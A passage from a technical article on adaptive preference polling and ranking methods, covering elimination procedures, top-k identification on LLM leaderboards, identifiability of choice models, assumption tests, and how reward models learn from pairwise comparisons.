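where K is again the number of options. With three options, p = 0.5 and an error tolerance of 5%, the formula gives 5.3, so M is 6 after rounding, the same as for the favourite alone.

If votes from the hardest population arrive at exactly their expected rates, A has twelve votes, B has six and C has three after 21 answers. A is then six votes ahead of B, so the company ranks A first and shows only B and C from then on. B's lead over C starts at three votes and grows by a third of a vote per answer, so it reaches six after nine more answers. The full ranking therefore takes about 30 answers, compared with 19.5 for finding the favourite alone.

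Here the display sets shrink by losing their most popular option first, whereas Nested Elimination removes the least popular first. While A is on display, most visitors pick it, so B's lead over C grows by only a seventh of a vote per answer. Yang and Feng prove that when the alternatives follow the same model, the best mix of displays for ranking the hardest population also removes the most popular options first. For three lamps, this mix collects 70% of the answers from the full display and 30% from the display of B and C, the same split as in the estimate.

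The term K − 1 is the number of neighboring pairs in the correct ranking. Any incorrect ranking reverses at least one of these pairs, which for three lamps are A and B, and B and C. A pair is reversed only if the lower option gets six votes ahead while both are on display, which happens with probability at most p^6, or 1/64. The probability of an incorrect ranking is therefore at most 2/64, or about 3.1%, which is within the tolerance.

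The parameter p now has to hold for every pair of neighbours in the ranking. If one losing lamp gets 97% as many picks as another, p must be at least 0.97, and working out which of the two ranks higher may take up most of the study.

A split can occur anywhere in the order. In the original lamp population, with p = 0.7 and M = 11, the gap between B and C grows faster than the gap between A and B. The company therefore separates C first, after about 55 answers, and separates A from B after about nine more. A version that could remove only the leader would need about 73 answers. In Yang and Feng's simulations, Nested Partition never did worse than a procedure of that kind.

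They also compared it with repeated searches for the best option, in which the company finds the favourite, removes it, and starts again with the rest. Each of the K − 1 searches gets an equal share of the error tolerance. For the three lamps with p = 0.5, this takes about 41 answers instead of 30. The difference grows with the number of options, as these estimates for ten options in the hardest population show:

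| Full ranking, 5% tolerance | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 58 answers | 1,992 answers |
| Nested Partition | 152 answers | 4,950 answers |
| Repeated searches | 390 answers | 17,700 answers |

Repeated searches throw away what earlier votes revealed about the remaining options, and each search needs its own strict threshold.

As delta shrinks, Nested Partition's average in the hardest population grows at the same rate as the lower bound. The proof is weaker for other p-separable populations, because Yang and Feng could not rule out that one of them takes Nested Partition longer. They prove that its worst case grows at most

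(1 + p)(K − 1) / (K − 1 + p)

times as fast as the best achievable worst case. (Their article prints the reciprocal.) The factor is 1.2 for the three lamps and never exceeds 1 + p. With two options it is 1, and Yang and Feng conjecture that it can be removed in general.

### Finding the top few

Many decisions need more than a single winner but less than a complete order. A company that wants the top two of ten lamps can run Nested Partition, keep only the group that contains the boundary between second and third place, and stop when a split falls there. The threshold still limits the chance of error, because any wrong pair includes some lamp but omits the one ranked directly above it. In the hardest population with p = 0.5, this takes about 48 answers. Nested Elimination needs as many to find the favourite alone, because its threshold is 14, while Nested Partition's is 8. With p = 0.9, finding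 the top two takes about 3,560 answers, while Nested Elimination finds the favourite in 2,249.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies this goal for people who compare two options at a time. Its example is someone who uses Arena to choose a language model. Visitors to this website enter a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena's leaderboard ranks all the models, but this person only wants a shortlist to test more carefully. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that counting wins is close to optimal when pairs are drawn at random in advance. Goldberger and Rudi instead ask which pair to show next.

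They assume a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry. A shortlist is wrong only if an option outside the true top k gets a score at least as high as an option inside it. They call a pair with one option inside the true top k and one outside it a *boundary pair*. For the top five of 100 models, 5 × 95 = 475 of the 4,950 pairs are boundary pairs.

Goldberger and Rudi treat the best allocation of comparisons as the solution to a game. A designer divides the comparisons among all the pairs, and an adversary chooses the boundary pair whose order is hardest to establish from the resulting data. Their algorithm learns the solution during the study. After each answer, it

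1. finds the scores that best fit all the answers so far;
2. checks, for every boundary pair in the estimated ranking, how much worse the data fit if that pair is reversed, and stops if all the differences exceed a threshold;
3. otherwise picks a boundary pair at random, works out which comparisons would best confirm its order, and shifts the allocation towards them.

The algorithm also spreads a shrinking fraction of comparisons evenly over all pairs, so that a few unlucky early answers cannot cause it to overlook a good option for long. As delta shrinks, the average number of comparisons matches the lower bound, including the constant.

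At ordinary tolerances, the stopping threshold is a weakness because it contains a term proportional to the sum of the squared scores. For 100 options spaced 0.1 apart, that sum is 833, whereas log(1/delta) is only 4.6 for a tolerance of 1%. The user can give the term a smaller weight, but that increases another part of the threshold. In simulations with a tolerance of 1%, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than its rivals when scores were random within a fixed range. When scores were evenly spaced, the number of comparisons it needed rose as options were added, while the number needed by an elimination method from *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* did not. Goldberger and Rudi acknowledge that in some cases even an allocation based on the true scores performs worse than existing methods because of the threshold.

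No allocation helps much when the options at the boundary are almost equal. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 rating points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth in May 2026. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the first would beat the fiftieth 57% of the time (the paper gives 53%). Neighbours would be about one point apart on average. A poll that stops at a fixed lead would need about 160,000 votes to separate two such neighbours with a 5% chance of error, almost twice the 89,000 in the paper's dataset, so a top ten drawn from such a list depends heavily on chance.

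Active collection may not help in these conditions. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) tried to learn which of five leading models people prefer for each kind of question, using votes from the same platform. After 300 comparisons, choosing the pairs actively did no better than choosing them evenly, and neither approach was much more accurate than guessing.

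Other leaderboards have a clear leader. *DSArena* (2026) ranks language models on data analysis using 2,038 human votes. Claude Opus 5 leads the second model by 133 points, with a 95% interval from 73 to 196, so a shortlist of one is easy to defend. That interval applies to a finished set of votes. Someone who recomputed it after every vote and stopped at the first clear lead would be wrong more than 5% of the time, so Goldberger and Rudi use a stricter threshold.

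### Close scores can hide disagreement

Models can have nearly equal scores because voters find them equally good, or because groups of voters have strong but opposite preferences. Moondra and colleagues found evidence of opposite preferences. When they fitted separate Bradley-Terry rankings by language, the scores were much further apart than in the global ranking. Small groups of votes produce wider spreads by chance, but the spreads for languages were also wider than those for random groups. Grok-4, one of the top five models globally, came last of 52 in the ranking from votes in Afro-Asiatic languages.

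They then looked for a few rankings that together predict most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% by the same standard. This comparison favours the five, because a vote counts as covered if any one of them fits. To predict a new vote, someone would have to know which of the five to use. The result still matters for shortlists, because a set of six models chosen to suit different groups covered twice as many votes as the top six of the global ranking.

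Five rankings and the share of people who hold each would describe the population's *spread of opinion*. Moondra and colleagues could divide the votes by language because the dataset records it. The lamp company has only one pick from each anonymous visitor, and no number of such picks is guaranteed to reveal the whole spread.

### Different populations with identical choices

Suppose the company adds a fourth lamp, D, and compares two possible populations:

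| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second population | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both populations, if a display includes both A and B, half the visitors pick each. If it includes only one of them, everyone picks that one. If it includes neither, the display is C and D, and half the visitors pick each. The two populations therefore have the same choice probabilities for every display.

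The two populations differ in which preferences go together. In the first, the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. If the company sold A and C as a bundle, half of the first population would get the lamp they prefer from each pair, but nobody in the second would.

*Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models*, by Susan, Golrezaei and two colleagues, proves the general result. Suppose two rankings in the population have the same options in their first i places, but order both those options and the remaining ones differently. Then no procedure that gets one pick per person can determine the distribution of rankings, even if it chooses the display sets actively. There must be at least two options in the first i places and two in the rest, so the problem first arises with four options. If the rankings are drawn at random, such a pair is likely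 to appear once there are about as many rankings as options.

The company can resolve the ambiguity by asking each visitor two questions. Suppose it offers a choice between A and B, then between C and D. Visitors in the first population always choose A and C or B and D, while visitors in the second always choose A and D or B and C. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) makes the general point that researchers can recover the distribution of preferences if they observe the same people's choices across the different sets. This approach requires people to keep the same ranking from one question to the next.

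A further assumption can also determine which population produced the choices. Lin (2026) reviews several such assumptions in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, including one for options with a natural order. If the lamps run from A to D in price and people differ only in how strongly they favour expensive lamps, the first population is possible. The second is not, because its A supporters prefer the cheaper lamp in one pair and the more expensive lamp in the other. Feng and Tang's model makes a stronger assumption, that one central ranking and one number determine the share of every ranking. But a formula with few parameters is not always enough. For choices among lotteries, Lin shows that one such family of preferences has a unique distribution when there are three possible prizes but not when there are four or more.

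### A graph of top-ranked sets

Susan and colleagues instead recover the part of the spread of opinion that single picks determine, and represent it as a graph. Each node is a set of options, labelled with the share of people who rank exactly those options at the top, in any order. Each arrow from a set S to S plus one more option, z, is labelled with the share of people who rank all of S first, in any order, and z next.

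For the original three lamps, the first arrows come from the full display, where 50% pick A, 35% pick B and 15% pick C. The company then withdraws one lamp at a time and sees where its supporters go. Without A, B's share rises from 35% to 60%, so 25% of people rank A first and B second. The other arrows follow in the same way:

| First choice | Second choice A | Second choice B | Second choice C |
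|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 25% | 25% |
| B | 25% | – | 10% |
| C | 15% | 0% | – |

Each node at the second level is a sum of arrows. A and B are the top two for 50% of people, A and C for 40%, and B and C for 10%. With three lamps, the first two places determine the last, so the table gives the complete distribution of rankings.

At each level, the rule is

share ranking S first, then z = P(z from all options outside S) − (sum of the shares ranking T first, then z, over all smaller subsets T of S)

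where T can be the empty set. The first term counts everyone who puts z above the other options outside S. Some of these people rank z so highly that it comes before part of S, and the sum removes them. Economists call the resulting quantities Block-Marschak polynomials, which *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) defines directly from the choice probabilities.

The two four-lamp populations have the same graph. Half the people go from the empty set to A and half to B. Both paths meet at the set of A and B, and from there half the people continue to C and half to D. The graph gives the share of people on each arrow, but not whether those who started with A went on to C or to D. It still contains everything that single picks could reveal, because the shares on the arrows determine the choice probabilities for every display set.

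### Why errors grow, and how set covers limit them

The company can only estimate the choice probabilities. The estimated 25% share of visitors who rank A first and B second is the difference between two noisy shares, so with 1,000 visitors per display its margin of error is about four percentage points. The four displays needed for three lamps take 4,000 answers in total, while Nested Partition ranks the lamps with about 64.

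Errors grow much larger at deeper levels because each estimate subtracts earlier estimates, which are themselves differences. Susan and colleagues give an example with eight options in which the estimate for one arrow counts the same observed share four times. In larger versions of the example, that count doubles with every three options added. With 29 options it is 512, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in that share changes the estimate by about 51 percentage points.

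Their remedy is to remove the unwanted people in a different way. In the eight-option example, the goal is to find the share of people who rank options 1 to 6 first, in any order, and option 7 next. A display of 7 and 8 attracts too many picks for 7, because some people rank 7 above part of the first six. In this population, all of those people rank 7 above option 5 or option 6. The company can therefore count them with three more displays:

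P(7 from {6, 7, 8}) + P(7 from {5, 7, 8}) − P(7 from {5, 6, 7, 8})

The first two terms double-count people who rank 7 above both 5 and 6, and the last term corrects for this. The company subtracts the result from 7's share in the display of 7 and 8. Each observed share now counts only once, so no error is multiplied.

Options 5 and 6 work here because every unwanted person ranks 7 above at least one of them. Finding a small group with this property is a version of *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection with as few sets as possible. An exact solution can take too long to compute, so the algorithm repeatedly adds whichever option covers the most remaining cases. It uses the arrows found at earlier levels to determine which cases exist.

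A group of c options requires up to 2^c displays, so the method is practical only when the groups are small. Susan and colleagues prove that groups are usually small if the common rankings are random, and that the number of answers needed then grows as a power of the number of options and common rankings. But the growth is steep. The bound for recovering the upper half of each ranking grows with the sixth power of the number of options and the fifth power of the number of common rankings. Real tastes are not random, but the algorithm can detect when a group is large and report that it needs more answers.

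They tested the method on the 5,000 sushi rankings that Feng and Tang also used. These data are difficult because 4,926 of the rankings are distinct. They drew a simulated customer for each answer and allowed up to 10,000 answers for each arrow. For comparison, they used the linear program of Farias and colleagues to fit a mixture of rankings to choices from fixed menus with three kinds of sushi missing.

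| | Top two | Top three | Top four | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in a set's share, graph method | 1.1 points | 2.6 points | 4.1 points | 7.7 points |
| Largest error, fixed menus | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | 4.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Sets wrongly added or missed, graph method | 1.7% | 8.9% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| Sets wrongly added or missed, fixed menus | 23% | 57% | 74% | 86% |

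The graph method is far better at finding which sets occur, but only a little better on the largest error. Susan and colleagues consider the accuracy good. That is fair for the top two, where ten kinds of sushi make 45 possible sets with an average share of 2.2%. It is less fair for the top five, where an error of 7.7 points is about nineteen times the average share of 0.4% across 252 possible sets.

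The study would also need far more answers than an ordinary survey collects. A graph of the top five places has up to 2,560 arrows to estimate, so the limit for the whole study is tens of millions of answers. Learning just the top two places takes far fewer, because the company needs only eleven displays: the full menu and the ten menus that each leave out one kind.

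## Checking whether the choices fit the assumptions

Nested Elimination ends with a clear leader whether or not the population has a consensus ranking, and software will fit Bradley-Terry scores to almost any table of wins. A finished study can therefore look sound even when its assumptions are false. In Heckel and colleagues' simulations, algorithms that relied on a model's structure began to fail when choices departed slightly from it. To notice this, the company has to know what to look for, and it often needs answers its procedure would not have collected.

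### Groups that disagree

Suppose the company runs Nested Elimination on the earlier population, in which 40% of people rank the lamps A, B, C, 35% rank them C, B, A, and 25% rank them B, C, A. B wins when paired with either of the other lamps but gets the fewest picks when all three are displayed. With p = 0.9 and an error tolerance of 5%, M is 39.

In the full display, the combined votes for A and C minus twice the votes for B grow by an average of 0.25 per answer (0.40 + 0.35 − 0.50). This difference reaches 39 after 156 answers, when A has about 62 votes, C has 55 and B has 39, and the company drops B. Visitors now see only A and C, and 60% of them pick C. C starts about eight votes behind and gains 0.2 votes per answer, so it needs another 234 answers to get 39 ahead. After 390 answers the company names C, although 65% of people prefer B to C.

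C is not the best lamp by any of the earlier definitions. It comes second to A in the full display and second to B in both the pairwise order and the Borda scores. Yet the company would report an error probability of at most 5%. A stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because for any large M, B drops out after about 4M answers and C wins after about 10M. A larger M makes this sequence more likely.

A leads C by 62 to 55 in the full display, but C leads A by about 140 to 94 in the pair. Under a consensus ranking, the same lamp would be ahead in both. These counts are only weak evidence against a consensus ranking, because A's lead could easily be luck, and the company stopped when C's lead was large, which exaggerates C's lead.

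A proper test uses a number of fresh answers fixed beforehand and checks whether two lamps swap places between display sets by more than chance would explain. For B and C, the expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 240 answers from the full display and 40 from the pair. A dependable test needs about twice as many. A and C would suit this test poorly because their shares of the full display differ by only five points, so reaching two standard errors would take about 1,200 answers. A smaller check is to compare the winner with each lamp that the company dropped. If 100 visitors choose between B and C, about 65 will pick B.

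More answers of the same kind cannot repair the result, so the company has to choose another target or report the groups separately. If it wants the Condorcet winner, it can use pairs. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that such a winner exists, and allow the other options to have no consistent order. One way to find the winner is to show directly that it beats every rival, which takes a number of comparisons on the order of

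log(1/delta) × (sum over all rivals of 1/gap²)

where the gap is the winner's share of the pair minus 50%. B's gaps are 0.10 against A and 0.15 against C, so the sum is 144.

### Similar options that split the vote

Near copies can produce the same reversal, as in the red-bus and blue-bus problem. Suppose A is a wooden lamp and B and C are almost identical brass ones. If 40% of people want wood and 60% want brass, A gets 40% of the choices when all three are shown and each brass lamp gets 30%, but either brass lamp beats A 60 to 40 when only those two are shown.

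The *nested logit model*, with its groups of close substitutes, allows for this. People first choose a group, or nest, and then an option within it. Within a group, the multinomial logit formula applies. The weight of a group in the first choice is

(sum of the strengths of its displayed members)^λ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. If a car and two buses all have strength 1, λ = 1 gives the multinomial logit prediction that a third of commuters drive. With λ = 0.5, the buses have a joint weight of 1.41 and 41% of commuters drive. With λ = 0, the second bus adds nothing to the weight of the group, and half of them drive.

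To find the groups, the company can withdraw options and see which of the remaining ones gain share. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* defines an option's *boost factor* as its share in a smaller set divided by its share in the full set. When the company withdraws C from the wood-and-brass display, B's share doubles from 30% to 60%, while A's stays at 40%. B's boost factor is 2 and A's is 1, so C's supporters regard B as the substitute.

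The same measurement distinguishes near copies from disagreeing groups. When the company withdraws an option from outside a nest, all members of the nest must have the same boost factor. Without A, for example, both brass lamps rise from 30% to 50%. In the 40/35/25 population, B and C cannot form a nest, because without A, B rises from 25% to 65% while C stays at 35%. They still look like substitutes when the company withdraws either one, because the other gains all of its picks.

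Withdrawing options one at a time would take as many sets as there are options. The paper's design instead gives each option a different binary number. For each digit, it uses one set of all the options with a 1 in that place and another of all those with a 0. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of options, one set contains the first without the second and another contains the second without the first. Ten options need four digits, which means eight sets plus the full set for comparison. A hundred options need seven digits, which means fifteen sets including the full set.

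If the market shares are exact and no two groups have the same boost by coincidence, this design identifies every group correctly. It uses few sets but can need many answers from each. The number of answers needed per set grows in proportion to 1/(ρ × Δ²), where ρ is the smallest share in the full set and Δ is the smallest shift the company has to detect in how two options split the picks that go to either of them. With a smallest share of 5% and a shift of ten percentage points, this factor is 2,000, and a logarithm and a constant increase the number further.

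Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, tested 72 kinds of contest on 70 million users over 21 days. Half the users saw the full list, and the rest saw one of 14 sets that left out about half the contests. Nested logit with groups inferred from these choices predicted later choices better than multinomial logit did, and better than nested logit with groups based on features such as the entry fee. One inferred group contained several winner-take-all contests with very different fees, which managers might not have put together in advance. Some substitution patterns do not divide into groups, however. On 5,000 choices of transport by San Francisco commuters, nested logit did no better than multinomial logit, and a more flexible model beat both.

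Once the company knows which lamps are near copies, it can add up the picks for those lamps to choose between wood and brass, then run a separate comparison to choose among the brass lamps.

### Testing a formula for the choice probabilities

Besides a stable order, the multinomial logit model requires the odds between any two options to be the same in every set. To test this for A and B, a company can show the pair to some visitors and all three lamps to others, ignore the picks for C, and compare A's share of the remaining picks. In the original lamp population, that share is 65% in the pair and 59% in the full display. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 960 answers from the pair and 1,140 from the full display. Nested Partition does not assume constant odds, so finding a difference would be no reason to distrust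 its ranking.

Luce himself estimated that testing for independence of irrelevant alternatives would take thousands of answers, according to Seshadri and Ugander (2020), *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*. Later tests, including a well-known one by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, estimate the model with and without one option and check whether the estimates differ. In simulations, these tests often rejected data that satisfied the assumption, even in very large samples, and often accepted data that violated it.

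Seshadri and Ugander prove that any general test needs many answers, because a violation may affect a single option in a single display set, and the researcher does not know which. If the test has to cover every possible set, the lower bound on the number of answers roughly doubles with every two options added. If it covers only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to the number of options. The practical lesson is to test the sets that the company will use, because it doesn't need to know how people would choose from sets it will never show.

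For pairs, Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, have a test that works for Bradley-Terry and for Thurstone's model. It divides the comparisons of each pair into two halves, fits the scores to the first half, and checks their predictions on the second. If an option wins w of the k comparisons in the second half and the fitted model predicts a probability f, the pair contributes

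w(w − 1) / (k(k − 1)) + f² − 2f × w/k

On average, this equals the squared difference between the true probability and f. Suppose the model predicts 60% and the option wins 14 of 20. The plain squared error is 0.01, but the formula gives −0.001, because chance alone would produce an error of about that size. The test adds the contributions from all the pairs and rejects the model if the total exceeds 95% of the totals in simulated data that fit the model.

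Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, now called Arena, and repeated it with many random divisions of the data. The test statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of divisions for small groups of language models, but in about 60% for 21 models. A single Bradley-Terry scale therefore fit the small groups well but the larger group badly. The poor fit could reflect a habit of favouring the first answer rather than disagreement about quality, because the test kept track of which answer appeared first.

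The test can pool weak evidence from many pairs. When every pair has k comparisons, the smallest average departure it can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk) for n options, so a study with many options needs only a few comparisons per pair. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that a departure on the order of 1/√n is enough to make a Bradley-Terry ranking differ from the Borda ranking. The guarantees for both tests require a list of pairs that does not depend on the answers, so a company that uses earlier answers to choose its pairs would need to run the test on a separate sample.

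### Near-ties

If two options are closer than the company's value of p allows, the order may still be consistent, but the stated error tolerance no longer holds. In the three-lamp study with M = 6, Nested Elimination's error bound rises from 4.7% to 79% if the closest ratio is really 0.8 instead of 0.5.

A long final stage is one sign of this. Suppose the company assumes p = 0.6, uses M = 15, and the last two lamps start level. If the assumption is true, the stage takes at most 60 answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 30. Two equally popular lamps would take 225 on average. The company should therefore doubt its value of p if the stage passes 150 answers. A short stage is weaker evidence that the value is right, since it may be luck.

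New answers give a better test. If p is 0.6, at least 62.5% of people prefer the better lamp in any pair. If the winner gets only 108 of 200 new picks against the runner-up, its share is 54%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 61%. That whole interval is below 62.5%, so the assumed p is too low. The company can then repeat the study with a higher p, but it has to bring back the lamps it dropped, because it dropped them using the p that was too low.

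The company would often do better to accept a lamp that is almost the best. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons (2017)* tests a procedure called Knockout, which looks for an option that no other option beats by more than a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.05, a lamp is acceptable if it wins at least 45% of its comparisons with every other lamp. Another procedure, which searched for the exact best option, needed more and more comparisons as the gaps between options narrowed. In simulated Mallows populations, Knockout still returned the best option in every run, except at the noisiest setting.

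If the company needs the exact Condorcet winner, it can sometimes avoid comparing the two closest lamps. Suppose X beats Y only 51% of the time, but a third lamp, Z, beats Y 80% of the time. Since a Condorcet winner loses to nobody, Z's victory rules out Y. The 1/gap² measure is about 11 for Z against Y, compared with 10,000 for X against Y. If X beats Z 60% of the time, ruling out Z adds another 100. Saad and colleagues' algorithm uses this shortcut. In each round, it searches all the options for a strong opponent to each remaining candidate, then drops the worst-performing eighth of the candidates.

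Searching for an opponent that beats an option convincingly takes extra comparisons, and it takes more when there are few such opponents. The search gains nothing under strong stochastic transitivity, because the winner is already every other option's strongest opponent. If a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, eliminating all but one option does not prove that the last one beats the rest.

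### Careless and hostile raters

Careless people can make a clear preference look like a near-tie. Suppose 65% of attentive visitors prefer A to B. If 40% of all visitors click at random, A's share falls to 59%, and the company needs p to be about 0.7 instead of 0.54. Half as many hostile raters would have the same effect if they deliberately reversed their choices.

When the company can identify the people who answer and ask each of them several questions, it can estimate their reliability. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each rater s a reliability β between −1 and 1:

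P(rater s prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of i − score of j)))

If i's score is one higher than j's, an ideal rater (β = 1) picks i 73% of the time, a random clicker (β = 0) 50%, and a hostile rater (β = −1) 27%.

The scores and the reliabilities depend on each other, so the BoRaEM algorithm alternates between estimating one and the other. It assigns higher reliability to raters whose picks agree with the current scores, then recalculates the scores so that reliable raters have more influence. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

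On 250,249 judgements of which of two photographed people was older, BoRaEM put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, against 79.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. The gain was small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the raters, plain Bradley-Terry became substantially less accurate, while BoRaEM and similar methods held up much better. On a smaller set of 11,763 judgements about reading difficulty, BoRaEM scored 69.6%, against 68.0% for plain Bradley-Terry and 70.0% for CrowdBT, an older reliability method. BoRaEM's advantage also shrank in simulations with few answers per rater, because there was too little evidence to estimate each rater's reliability.

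Unlike a question about someone's age, a question about taste in lamps has no correct answer. In the 40/35/25 population, some people rank the lamps A, B, C and others rank them in exactly the reverse order. Fitting a model with one scale and a reliability for each rater could class one of these groups as hostile. The formula can't determine which group is honest, because reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researcher needs outside knowledge to settle that, such as responses to questions with a known answer.

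Repeating a question later with the positions swapped is a safer check for matters of taste. Someone with an unusual but real preference will tend to pick the same lamp again, while someone who always clicks on the left will pick the other one. Randomising positions in the main study also helps, because people who always click on one side then pick lamps at random, which adds noise but does not favour any lamp.

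### Who sees which options

If a company uses records from its shop instead of a designed poll, different people may have seen different pairs. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups, and 80% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer lamp A to lamp B, so 55% of the population prefers A. If one in ten members of the first group sees both lamps, but half of the second group does, A wins only 38% of the recorded choices. More records of the same kind would make the company more confident in the false conclusion that most people prefer B.

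A sign of this problem is that the people who see different display sets differ, for instance in age, region or past purchases. If the company knows each group's chance of seeing the pair, it can weight each answer by the inverse of that chance. Here an answer from the first group counts ten times and one from the second group twice, which restores A's share to 55%. The correction fails if exposure depends on something the company did not record, or if some group never sees the pair. When exposure is rare, a few heavily weighted answers can also dominate the result.

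Assigning display sets at random avoids the problem, but an elimination study does not assign them all at random. Early visitors see the full display, and later ones see only the remaining options. If the study starts on a weekday and ends at the weekend, a change in the audience can look like an effect of the smaller set. The company can guard against this by continuing to show the full display to a few randomly chosen visitors until the study ends.

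### A checklist

1. Before the first answer arrives, write down the target, p and the error tolerance, and decide which failures would change the decision.
2. Reserve about a fifth of the budget for validation, and do not let those answers influence the elimination. If this is too few to detect a reversal that matters, increase it.
3. Randomise positions and, as far as possible, who sees which set. Record the set, the time and any relevant facts about the audience.
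4. Compare the winner with the runner-up and with any dropped option that might beat it. If the order changes between sets, withdraw options one at a time to distinguish near copies from disagreeing groups.
5. Check whether the winner's margin is consistent with p. If the analysis uses Bradley-Terry or multinomial logit, also test the formula on the sets that matter.
6. Allow for the number of checks. Among 45 pairs that all fit, separate tests at the 5% level would raise about two false alarms.
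7. If a check fails and the company changes its method, collect new validation answers for the new result.

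## What a reward model recovers from comparisons

The lamp company could check its assumptions by showing the same few designs to more visitors, but a developer who trains a reward model can rarely do the same with answers and raters. In reward modeling, the rater is the respondent, the answers are the options, and the prompt is the context of the choice. Each prompt therefore has its own ranking, and a training set may contain tens of thousands of prompts.

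### Why the network needs features

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with Arena's leaderboard. At the time, the leaderboard ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, so each model had appeared in about 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. If every answer had its own score, as every lamp did, the best fit would put each winner's score infinitely far above the loser's, and the comparisons would not determine the order of answers from different pairs.

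The network therefore scores answers by features they share. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction. The developer takes a trained language model, removes its last layer, and adds one that turns the model's internal description of a prompt and answer into a single number. The description is itself a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. If the new layer gives each feature a weight, then

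P(first answer preferred) = logistic(sum over features of weight × (value in first answer − value in second answer))

This is logistic regression on the differences between the two descriptions. Suppose the only features are whether an answer names the right president, with a weight of 1.5, and whether it warns that the information may be out of date, with a weight of 0.5. An answer with both features beats an answer with neither 88% of the time. Weights learned from questions about South Africa also score answers about France that no rater has seen. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights.

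A developer can replace the logistic formula but still needs some assumption that links answers across comparisons. Heckel and colleagues' procedure counts each option's wins separately, so it does not work when each option appears only once.

Sun and colleagues prove that a network's score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true score varies smoothly with the features and few comparisons have an almost certain outcome. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With 4,096 features and one plausible choice of smoothness constants, halving the main term of the error bound would take 2^1025 times as many comparisons. Networks learn useful scores from far fewer comparisons, presumably because only a few combinations of features matter.

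Scoring answers by shared features can also cause errors that giving each answer its own score would not. Suppose a network scores answers only by their length. Answer C has one sentence, A has ten, and B has A's ten plus a sentence of padding. Every rater ranks A first, B second and C third. Raters prefer a much longer answer in two of the three comparisons and a slightly shorter one in the third, so the best fit gives length a positive weight of about 0.36 per sentence. The network then predicts that 59% of raters prefer B to A, when none do, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that such failures can occur with any of a broad class of training losses when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They report that later work extends the theorem to richer networks.

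### When the comparisons fit Bradley-Terry

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out when the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the choice probabilities in a dataset. For each prompt, there must be a positive number h for every answer such that

(how often i wins against j) / (how often j wins against i) = h(i) / h(j)

for every pair that raters compare. The logarithm of h is then the score. With three answers, the condition means that odds multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A has to beat C by six to one.

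This check needs a loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. When each answer appears in only one pair, there are no loops, so giving each answer its own score could reproduce almost any data. The formula may then be wrong for the population, and the developer couldn't tell from the results for individual answers.

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on how a developer produces the data. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, with

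score of an answer = log(its probability among preferred answers / its probability among rejected answers)

For example, suppose preferred answers are A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and rejected answers are A, B and C with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. The scores are then 0.92, 0 and −0.92. A beats B with odds of 2.5 to one and beats C with odds of 6.25 to one, which is 2.5 squared, as the formula implies.

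Developers can meet this condition by generating preferred answers with a strong model and rejected ones with a weak model. The score then measures how much more often the strong model gives a particular answer than the weak model does. It therefore rewards anything more common in the strong model's answers, such as a particular phrase, whether or not people like it.

The independence condition fails when someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that Bradley-Terry may not fit. It may still fit, because independence is sufficient for Bradley-Terry but not necessary. For example, when raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula in choosing between two randomly drawn answers, the preferred and rejected answers are generally not independent.

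### What training finds when the formula is wrong

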